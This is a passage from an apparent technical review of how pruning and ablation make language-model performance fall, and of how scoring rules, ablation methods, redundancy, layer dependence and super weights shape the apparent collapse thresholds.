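A threshold depends on how the parts are ranked for removal as well as on the model. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent chose which MLP neurons to prune from a small language model. Removing a random 5 percent of the neurons cut accuracy on one task from 88 to 48 percent, while removing either of two sets chosen by the agent, containing 12.5 to 15 percent of the neurons, left it at 84 to 86 percent. *Scalpel and Brush* does not infer a general critical threshold, because the number and choice of neurons changed together.

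A plausible ranking can do worse than random removal. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons and read next-token predictions from every layer. Removing neurons at random preserved 88 percent of the original accuracy on this measure, while ranking them by the size of their weights preserved 67 percent. Without the random control, the 67 percent figure might look like evidence that GPT-2 needs more than 70 percent of its neurons.

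### Right answers that never end

Between 25 and 30 percent, where the 7B maths model had its big drop, its runaway rate also rose from 46 percent to nearly 100 percent. Siam and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the result was right, even if the model then went on repeating itself. At 30 percent, 68.7 percent of the answers were right and 99.7 percent were runaways, so at least 68.4 percent were both.

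A stricter rule, counting an answer only if the model stopped after giving it, would have produced a very different curve from the same outputs. Accuracy would be between 37 and 54 percent with 25 percent of the parts removed, depending on how many of the outputs that didn't stop were right, and at most 0.3 percent with 30 percent removed. The rule actually used gives a decline from 83 to 69 percent. The difference may be easy for a user to remove, since Siam and colleagues show that a program can halt the model once it has written its final answer in the required box.

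The 7B code model failed differently. At 35 percent, its accuracy had halved, but its runaway rate was only 13 percent, so most of its failures were probably programs that ended normally and didn't work.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, separated wrong answers from unfinished ones in models that write out long chains of reasoning. They zeroed individual weights instead of deleting neurons, and counted an answer as correct only if the model finished. On competition-style problems that the unpruned 7B model had solved, raising the share of zeroed weights from 50 to 60 percent lowered accuracy from 91.7 to 77.8 percent. Nearly all of this drop came from unfinished answers, which rose from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

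On a harder set of problems, with half the weights zeroed, Nguyen and colleagues raised the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536. The share of unfinished answers fell from 42.5 to 12.5 percent, but accuracy hardly changed. On the easier set, 41 percent of the 60-percent model's unfinished answers already contained the right result, typically in the first seventh of the text, so the model could often solve the problem even when it didn't give a final answer.

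The required format can have a similar effect. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored each attention head by masking it and measuring the increase in loss, then used those scores to decide which weights to zero. They graded only the last line of the model's output. With half its weights zeroed, Llama-3-8B got 6.9 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get about 50 percent. Most outputs probably had no usable last line, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model could still work out the answer.

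In Sheth and colleagues' tests, accuracy did not always fall as more weights were removed. With Wanda, a standard pruning method that combines the size of a weight with the size of its input, Llama-3-8B scored 59.5 percent on GSM8K at 10 percent sparsity and 72.1 percent at 20 percent. They tested only 10, 20 and 50 percent sparsity, which is too few levels to show where performance drops sharply.

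### What fine-tuning restored

Siam and colleagues then trained the cut models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. The maths models trained on about 7,500 GSM8K training problems and the code models on 7,000 programming examples, with two passes through each set. The table shows accuracy after this training, in percent.

| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
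|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.1 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 48.8 |
| 15% | 90.3 | 78.7 | 82.9 | 51.2 |
| 25% | 86.1 | 69.5 | 78.0 | 43.3 |
| 30% | 80.6 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 32.3 |
| 35% | 73.8 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 31.1 |

With 35 percent of parts removed, training restored between 43 and 59 percent of the accuracy each model had lost. It also almost eliminated the bend in the 7B maths curve, where the drop between 25 and 30 percent shrank from 14.2 points to 5.5. At 30 percent removed, the runaway rate fell from 99.7 to 22.8 percent. At 35 percent, the 7B code model had no runaways after training.

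The smaller code model recovered almost none of its early drop in score. With 5 percent of the neurons removed, training raised its score from 47.6 to 48.8 percent, still 14 points below the original. The versions with 10 and 15 percent removed ended up slightly higher, by only three or four exercises. Siam and colleagues did not report results for fine-tuned versions of the uncut models, so part of the improvement may come from additional training on the task rather than from repairing the damage caused by removing neurons.

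### A score that compounds errors

Runaway outputs and missing answer lines are failures that a researcher can see by reading the text. A score can also distort the curve when every output is tidy. Suppose a task takes L steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its accuracy is then

A = p^L

On a 20-step task, accuracy is 82 percent when per-step reliability is 0.99, 36 percent when it is 0.95 and 12 percent when it is 0.90. At 0.90, the model still gets nine steps in ten right, but its low accuracy makes it look as if it has nearly lost the ability.

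This argument comes from a debate about what happens as models get larger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used it to explain "emergent abilities", which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. In the paper's tests, GPT-3 models of different sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy, which required every digit to be right, jumped with size, while the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly.

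Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. They also blamed small test sets. A test with N questions can't measure a success rate much below 1/N, and when they added questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance at arithmetic. Similarly, a pruned model that scores zero on HumanEval might still solve one exercise in 500.

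Their formula also applies to models that shrink. If each cut quadruples the error per step, from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.6 and then 6.4 percent, accuracy on a 20-step task goes from 98 to 92, 72 and 27 percent. Accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply, even though each cut multiplies the per-step error by the same factor. On a single-step task, the same model's accuracy would fall only from 99.9 to 93.6 percent.

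Taking logarithms undoes the compounding:

−ln A = L × (−ln p)

The left side can be computed from published accuracies, and the number of steps only changes its scale. If compounding alone produced the 7B maths model's drop, −ln A should rise smoothly. Instead, it goes from 0.15 at 20 percent to 0.19 at 25 percent, 0.38 at 30 percent and 0.55 at 35 percent. The increase between 25 and 30 percent is more than five times the previous one, so the bend remains after the correction and is relatively sharper than in the raw accuracies. This rules out only the simple version of the argument, because the steps of a real solution aren't independent and problems differ in length. For the 7B code model, −ln A rises more gradually, by 0.10 to 0.17 in each increment after 15 percent.

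### Do jumps survive smoother scores?

Several replies to Schaeffer and colleagues found jumps that don't depend on an all-or-nothing score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, a squared error between predicted and true probabilities. Both scores still improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and found that they still fell into two clusters when measured by the worst loss on any single token of the answer, which can't jump unless the model's predictions do.

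*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence across BIG-Bench. The formula divides the overall gain by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an emergence score of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, despite the jump from 20 to 90.

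These results concern models being scaled up or trained, so they don't establish that any pruned model's performance really drops suddenly. They do show that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes the same middle position and adds that it is unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

For pruning, the evidence points to a smooth decline at first. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, predicted the performance of pruned models from the unpruned performance and the share removed, with an average error below 7 percent when they extrapolated. But they also identified critical shares beyond which recovery fails. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) fits a smooth law to the loss itself:

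ΔL = ḡ · δw + C·m^η

The first term is the average gradient times the change in the weights, the same linear estimate that attribution patching uses for activations. In the second term, m measures how much of what the capability uses has been removed, and C and η are fitted constants. The law explained between 82 and 99.6 percent of the variance across 24 combinations of model and capability. The fit covers only sizes before the cliff, so it doesn't show whether the loss stays smooth after that.

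Errors compounding across steps can't explain all the damage that pruning does to reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a model that had some of its layers removed and was then trained on nearly 100 billion more tokens. The model was still worse at simple arithmetic that needs no multi-step answer.

Even a continuous score can make a decline look more abrupt than it would on another scale. Nguyen and colleagues replayed finished solutions from the unpruned model and recorded the probability that the pruned 7B model gave to the end-of-reasoning marker at the right place. It was 0.996 with 50 percent of the weights zeroed, 0.924 with 60 percent and 0.040 with 70 percent. The second drop is about 12 times the first, partly because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0 and so flatten out at both ends. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which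 has no such limits, the figures are about 5.5, 2.5 and −3.2, and the second drop is about twice the first. The decline speeds up on both scales, but much of its apparent abruptness comes from using probabilities.

### Choices that hold until they flip

Multiple-choice scores, and any score based on which of two answers ranks higher, can hide a decline for a long time. In the names task from the first section, suppose GPT-2 Small's logit difference on one prompt shrinks from 3.6 to 0.1. The model still ranks "Mary" higher, so the answer counts as right. If one more small cut lowers the difference to −0.1, the answer counts as wrong.

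Over many prompts, accuracy is the share whose margin is above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this as

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a continuous score and τ the threshold it must pass. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and pruning lowers their average steadily from 3 to 0. Accuracy goes from 99.9 percent to 97.7, then to 84.1 and finally to 50 percent. The first third of the decline costs about 2 points and the last third costs 34.

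The number of answers that change therefore depends on how many margins were close to zero beforehand, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found across nine families of compressed models. Answers can flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so accuracy may not show the changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found compressed models that had nearly the same accuracy as the originals but got different questions right. The paper recommends reporting the share of flipped answers and the KL divergence alongside accuracy.

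The answer format can change the verdict on a pruned model. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the same questions in nine languages before and after Wanda zeroed half its weights. They divided each drop in accuracy by the most that accuracy could fall in that format. The result averaged 0.21 when the model wrote an answer without seeing options, 0.10 when it wrote an answer after seeing four options, and 0.05 when researchers only compared the probabilities of the options.

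Many of the lost answers were near misses. When the pruned model failed to write the right answer but still chose it from the options, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth. Accuracy fell from 46.9 to 37.8 percent when Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token. When they sampled ten answers and counted a question as correct if any was right, it fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 percent. Ten attempts make a generous test, but the result shows that pruning mostly reordered the likely answers rather than removing the right ones. The scoring was also sometimes harsh. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which Wen and colleagues count as wrong even though 1427 is in the 15th century.

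The same pruned model can look nearly intact on one test and badly damaged on another. Multiple-choice scores tend to drop sharply only after the model has lost the ability to write good answers, while exact-match scores may drop sharply when it still has the information.

### What takes the place of the removed parts

In circuit studies, the performance curve also depends on the ablation method, as García-Carrasco and colleagues found when they replaced deleted components with zeros instead of averages.

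Miller and colleagues tested the hand-found names circuit in several ways without changing which heads it contained. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87 percent by mean-ablating whole heads at the token positions outside the circuit. Ablating individual edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores, with a median across prompts well above 100 percent. Switching from mean to interchange ablation of the heads lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Computing the averages over more sentences raised the scores. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

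The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 75 and 150 percent, for a mean of 112.5 percent. When the full model's difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage can become enormous, and Miller and colleagues saw values in the tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore have good average faithfulness even if it is much too weak or much too strong on many prompts.

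These measurement choices move the collapse threshold. With a tolerance of 15 percent, a circuit that scores 87 percent passes. If a different ablation scored the same circuit a few points lower, it would fail, and the task would appear to need more parts. The size of the shift varies with the task. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studied circuits for editing strings of symbols, found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

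Li and Subramani describe another option, optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This is the most lenient test that uses a constant, so if performance still collapses, no other constant would have prevented it on the same data.

### Removing everything else, or letting it interfere

The usual sufficiency test switches off everything outside the circuit at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier this test is to pass than one in which the other parts may stay on. The paper splits each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of subcomponents, and uses these as the parts instead of heads or neurons. Each subcomponent reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. About 10,000 of them are active in the model as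 a whole.

For a single prediction, they trained an importance value between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and kept as few subcomponents as possible. In the lenient version, each subcomponent is multiplied by its importance, so all the unimportant ones are removed together. In the adversarial version, an optimiser searches for the combination of full and partial removals among the unimportant ones that most damages the prediction, and the prediction must still hold under that combination. The table gives the number of subcomponents left.

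| Prompt | Next token | Full model's probability | Lenient | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" | "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost" | "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| "< u , v" | ">" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

With only its six subcomponents active, the princess circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. Under adversarial masking, that probability falls below 0.0005. A 14-subcomponent circuit for the same prompt, chosen using random instead of adversarial removals, failed just as completely. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress other pathways that would predict something else. Those pathways are off when only the six are active, so the circuit doesn't need to suppress them.

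The bracket prompt shows that lenient masking can hide a part's importance. Removing the circuit's attention outputs in layer 1 (the second of four layers, numbered from zero) from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part circuit left the probability at about 1.000 under lenient masking but lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masking. These outputs would therefore appear dispensable on a size curve measured with lenient masking.

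The adversarial count is an imperfect measure of the circuit's true size. Even the 150-part princess circuit falls to 0.443 under attack, so it still leaves something out. An adversary can also create combinations of partly removed subcomponents that never occur in the working model. Which count is more useful depends on the purpose. Six subcomponents can be a fair answer for that one prediction if the aim is to delete the rest of the model, but explaining the full model also requires the parts that keep the rest from disrupting the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the literature on sub-networks has underestimated the size of circuits by leaving out such parts.

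### What it takes to call a cliff real

Two tests with different weaknesses are much stronger evidence than one steep curve. The first measurement to add is a continuous score on fixed text. A researcher can feed the cut model correct solutions written in advance and record the loss on each token. An early mistake then can't spoil the rest of the answer, and a missing stop signal can't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If this loss also rises sharply at the same size, compounding errors and formatting aren't the cause. For choices between answers, the margin between them serves the same purpose, and plotting it in logits avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1.

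Written answers still need testing because they are what users receive. Reports should count wrong, unfinished and unreadable answers separately and state the token limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking whether a jump survives rewording the prompts and appears within groups of similar questions. A maths test could group problems by solution length. If errors merely compound, −ln A should grow in proportion to the number of steps, and long problems should fail well before short ones. If the model has lost something that every solution needs, short and long problems should fail at about the same size.

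Performance also has to be measured at enough points around the drop. The 7B maths model's fall between 25 and 30 percent could be a sudden break at 27 percent or a steady decline across the interval, and only measurements within that range could distinguish the two. Results for single prompts help because an average can decline smoothly while individual prompts fail abruptly at different sizes. The test set has to be large enough that the drop clearly exceeds its standard error.

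Finally, researchers have to vary which parts they remove and how they remove them. A drop that appears under one ranking and disappears under another comes from the order of removal. Random cuts of the same size control for lost capacity, and a second type of ablation shows whether the removed parts or their replacements cause the failure. The drop in the 7B maths model is far larger than the sampling error and remains after correcting for compounding. But Siam and colleagues used one ranking, tested no cuts between 25 and 30 percent, and did not report the loss on fixed solutions, so it isn't yet clear whether the model lost mathematical ability or control over its output.

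## Why does performance collapse instead of fading?

Scoring rules cause some sudden drops in performance, but not all of them. If a drop remains on a smoother score, its cause is probably inside the network. Researchers have proposed four such causes. Backup components may compensate for removed ones until no backups are left. Layers may build on the output of earlier layers, so that removing too many leaves the answer unfinished. The cut may remove one of a few weights on which the whole model relies. Or the network may undergo a phase transition, an abrupt change in a whole system, as when water freezes. Experiments on language models support the first three, but most of these experiments removed a few parts from a full model and did not shrink it to a circuit. More than one cause can operate in the same model.

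### When later parts make up for a loss

Wang and colleagues saw backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small's names circuit, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The paper used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, to compare two measures of an attention layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct effect and may also break later layers.

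Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, after attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 raised the top answer's logit more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 percent of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training and so might encourage backups. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have some other cause.

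Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many later heads in several model families showed some self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the ablated model did better than the original.

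Part of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and everything still in the stream counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

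If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling ratio is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.51 and regains 0.2, for a net loss of 0.31. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this rescaling, which doesn't rely on a set of backup components that further cuts could exhaust.

Both studies ablated one layer or one head at a time. Their results help explain why early cuts reduce performance so little, but they don't show that performance collapses later because no backups remain. Testing that requires removing several parts together.

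### AND, OR and additive edges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, did this for the edges of GPT-2 Small. They sorted the edges that enter the same component by how those edges combine. For two edges of equal strength, the receiving component's effect on the output would be:

| Relation | Both edges kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
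| AND | Full | None | None |
| OR | Full | Full | None |
| Additive | Full | Half | None |

Removing single edges from an intact model misses the OR edges, so Chen and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which starts with the corrupted prompt and restores clean values one edge at a time. Restoring one OR edge is enough to reactivate the receiver, while restoring one AND edge has no effect. Edges that show up only in the first experiment are AND edges, those that show up only in the second are OR edges, and those that show up in both are additive.

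The labels were checked on the names task by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect on the output. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second additive edge increased the damage. The OR edges came almost entirely from heads with the same role in the circuit found by hand, as expected if those heads are interchangeable. AND edges tended to come from heads with different roles.

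Removing OR edges produces the pattern that exhaustion requires, with no loss at first and a sudden loss at the end. But additive edges contributed much more to the output than either other kind, and performance on a task that depended only on additive edges would fade. It's also unclear how common OR edges are, since ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds while Edge Pruning found far more additive edges. The labels also depend on comparing two circuits of similar size. If one is much larger, some additive edges are mislabeled.

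### A toy model of running out of spares

Suppose a task needs five functions, four interchangeable parts can perform each function, and each part survives a random cut with probability q. A function is lost only if all four of its parts go, which happens with probability (1 − q)⁴. The task needs all five functions, so the probability that it still works is

(1 − (1 − q)⁴)⁵

The table compares this with a task that has no spares and with a larger task with fifty functions and twenty parts for each.

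| Share of parts kept (q) | 5 functions, no spares | 5 functions, 4 parts each | 50 functions, 20 parts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 72% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 25% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 7% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Spares delay the failure, but with four per function it still isn't very abrupt. Success declines over most of the range from 60 to 20 percent of parts kept. The larger system fails more abruptly, since it almost always works with 30 percent of its parts and almost never with 10 percent. These figures are averages over many random cuts. After any one cut, the model either can do the task or can't, so a single pruned model can fail suddenly even where the average curve is smooth.

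Researchers usually remove parts in ranked order rather than at random, and the ranking can make performance collapse at almost any circuit size. An ideal ranking of the twenty parts in the smaller system would keep one part for each function. The task would then work perfectly with five parts, or 25 percent, and fail completely with four. A ranking made on the intact model could do far worse, because it may discard interchangeable parts together. If it ranked all four parts for one function last, the task would fail with 80 percent of the parts remaining.

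The toy model ignores that real backups only partly replace what they back up, that one part may serve several functions, and that the parts left in a small circuit may interact more strongly. It also assumes that all five functions are necessary, which is why the exponent is 5. So even the simplest account of redundancy includes a chain of steps that fails if any one is missing.

### Layers that build on each other

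Layer pruning, which deletes whole layers, is the clearest setting in which to look for such a chain. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, studied it in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-4B, using multiple-choice questions. They took the residual stream after each layer, applied the model's final normalisation and vocabulary matrix as if that layer were the last, and read off a logit for each option. The decision margin at layer l, averaged over N questions, is

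DM(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ (logit of the right option − highest logit of a wrong option)

If the right option has a logit of 2.1 and the best wrong one has 1.5, the margin for that question is 0.6.

The average margin stayed negative through the early layers and then turned positive quite suddenly, at layer 18 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, the same option scored highest in the readout for nearly every question. The top choices then spread across the options before the correct ones began to score highest. Shi and colleagues call the layers before the change of sign the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase.

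They then deleted one layer at a time, always choosing the layer whose output differed least from its input, and rescored the remaining layers after each deletion. If accuracy fell sharply, they went back and tried a different set of layers. The procedure mostly removed late layers first. When enough of the silent phase remained, the margin still turned positive before the end of the network. When they deleted more layers, the margin stayed negative through to the output, and accuracy collapsed.

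Counting layers gives a rough estimate of where the collapse should happen. If a model needs every layer up to its transition, it can lose only the later ones. That is 14 of 32 layers in Llama-3-8B (44 percent), 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B (41 percent) and 6 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (17 percent). The Qwen model did collapse much earlier than the two Llama models. Across combinations of model and task, the transition layer correlated at −0.96 with the share of layers that could be removed before the collapse.

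That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on three models, two of which have nearly the same transition layer. It mainly reflects the difference between the Llama models and Qwen3-4B. These models also differ in size, depth and training, so many other properties of Qwen3-4B could explain its early failure.

Comparing the cut model's internal states with the full model's gives more direct evidence. After half of Llama-3-8B's layers were removed, the average state at its final layer most closely resembled layer 24 of the original. At the token where the model had to choose an option, the final state resembled only layer 9. Much of the text processing had apparently survived, but the answer was still at an early stage.

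Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the cut versions of Llama-3-8B for three passes over the training data. With 37.5 percent of the layers removed, this partly restored the change of sign. With 40.6 or 43.8 percent removed, the margin improved but stayed negative. They conclude that training can't rebuild the missing depth, but the experiment supports this only for a short fine-tuning run.

### How far the layer study can be trusted

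An intermediate layer may represent the answer in a form that the final vocabulary matrix can't read, so the readout may miss it. The margin also compares the right option with the best of three wrong ones. If an early layer's logits were pure noise, the best wrong option would usually beat the right one, and the average margin would be negative. The margin therefore changes sign where the evidence for the right answer becomes strong enough to win, and some of that evidence may be present much earlier.

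Some of the study's results don't fit a strict division into two phases. The fourth layer the procedure removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, deep in the silent phase, and the model did not collapse. In the Llama models, the procedure removed early layers only after many late ones, so the damage could reflect the total number of missing layers as much as their position. Shi and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by adding noise to the activations, and found that small amounts in the silent phase did far more harm than larger amounts in the decisive phase. But noise added early also passes through more layers, so it has more chances to grow.

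They tested position more directly by deleting only one or two layers of Llama-3-8B. The table shows percent accuracy on five of their seven tasks.

| Layers deleted | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72.3 | 47.4 | 57.0 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| 19 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 77.8 |

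Layer 17, just before the transition, clearly matters more than layer 19 for the first three tasks, but hardly at all for PIQA and BoolQ. Those three tasks have four options per question, and the other two have two. Perhaps layers 17 and 18 do more to select among several options than to work out the answer. If so, part of the collapse comes from the multiple-choice format, and a model that writes its answers freely might fail at a different size. Shi and colleagues name open-ended generation as the main gap in their study.

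The choice of layers also matters. With 31 percent of Llama-3-8B's layers removed and the model then fine-tuned, their procedure gave an average accuracy of 84.6 percent on the seven tasks, compared with 50 to 63 percent for three earlier pruning methods. Dependence between layers may limit how many can be removed, but most methods fail before they reach that limit.

### A few weights that the whole model needs

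Removing a single parameter can also make performance collapse. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that setting one parameter to zero can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such parameters super weights. Llama-7B has one, in the matrix that returns an MLP block's result to the residual stream. According to Apple, where the researchers worked, removing thousands of other unusually large weights did only slight damage, even though some were larger than the super weight.

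Finding a super weight takes one forward pass. Each output of a matrix is a sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

If one input xⱼ and one output yᵢ are both very large, the weight Wᵢⱼ that connects them is probably what makes the output so large. The researchers test this by setting the weight to zero and checking whether the model fails. The large output stays in the residual stream through all later layers, whatever the prompt. According to Apple, it makes common words such as "the" less likely, and without it these words take probability away from meaningful ones.

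Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models. They set between one and six published super weights to zero in each, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. It went from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 10 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. But OLMo-7B's accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, another case in which a multiple-choice test understated the damage.

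Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix in five other models, and nothing happened. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal. The test can't show that, because they chose the weights by size instead of looking for huge activations, and Apple had already found that size is a poor guide to which weights matter.

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a few experts in mixture-of-experts models create the same kind of huge activation. DeepSeek-R1 has 10 such experts out of 15,677. Removing those 10 cut its average score on five reasoning and coding tests from 75.6 to 1.8 percent, while removing randomly chosen experts left it at 75.5. Perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so a model that still predicts ordinary text fairly well can lose nearly all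 its ability to solve long problems.

In the Ceramic AI blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single super weights in several mixture-of-experts models. All except Qwen3's could still write coherent text without the candidate weights. The Qwen3 model's three super weights lie in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

Researchers disagree about why the huge activations matter. Su and colleagues link them to attention sinks, tokens (often the first in the text) that receive a large share of many heads' attention regardless of their content. Removing the super experts destroyed these sinks. Wesel also saw attention to the first token fall in Qwen3, but notes that the super-weight researchers had considered the two phenomena unrelated. The size of the activations doesn't seem to determine how well a model predicts text. Across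 models trained from scratch with different optimisation settings, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that the largest activations varied mostly independently of perplexity. A trained model may therefore depend on a huge activation that a differently trained one could do without.

### Critical parts that back each other up

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small sets of critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a short text, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked ones to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 13 neurons in most models, and 45 at most. Most of these neurons are in the same kind of matrix as the super weights.

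For two small Llama models, they tested every combination of the four critical neurons. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The jump also appears in the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so the scale of perplexity isn't responsible for it. In the smaller model, the loss rises from 2.9 to at most 3.2 with three neurons removed, then to 14.3 with all four. Guessing every token in the vocabulary with equal probability would give a loss of about 11.8.

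Part of this pattern follows from the search procedure, which stops at the first neuron whose removal causes a collapse, so removing the earlier ones can't have caused one. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that removing any other three of the four neurons is also harmless. That result is a small-scale OR relation, in which any one of the four is enough to keep the model running. It combines redundancy with critical weights, and it is the clearest evidence here that a model can lose its backups one by one with little effect and then fail when it loses the last one.

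When Qin and colleagues removed the critical sets from three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores on all seven of their benchmarks fell to zero. Losing a critical set is therefore a poor explanation for a moderate drop like that of the 7B maths model, which still answered 69 percent of problems correctly after its sharpest fall. It is a more plausible explanation when a pruned model stops producing usable text.

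### Pruning as a phase transition

Physicists have a theory of sudden change in systems with many connected parts. In percolation, its simplest example, links disappear at random from a large grid. Most points stay connected at first, but when the share of links left falls near a critical value, the large connected cluster breaks up. The break is more abrupt in bigger grids. Close to the critical point, quantities such as the size of the cluster follow power laws, and systems that look different can have the same exponents.

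In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) looked for this behaviour in two small image classifiers, a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one. Each classifier sorted handwritten digits or Japanese characters into ten classes. The researchers removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps and retrained the network after each step. They could remove about 98 percent of the connections with little loss of performance, but the fully connected network's performance collapsed when roughly 1 percent remained.

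They described the drop with two power laws:

A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ and PE ∝ (p − p_c)^θ

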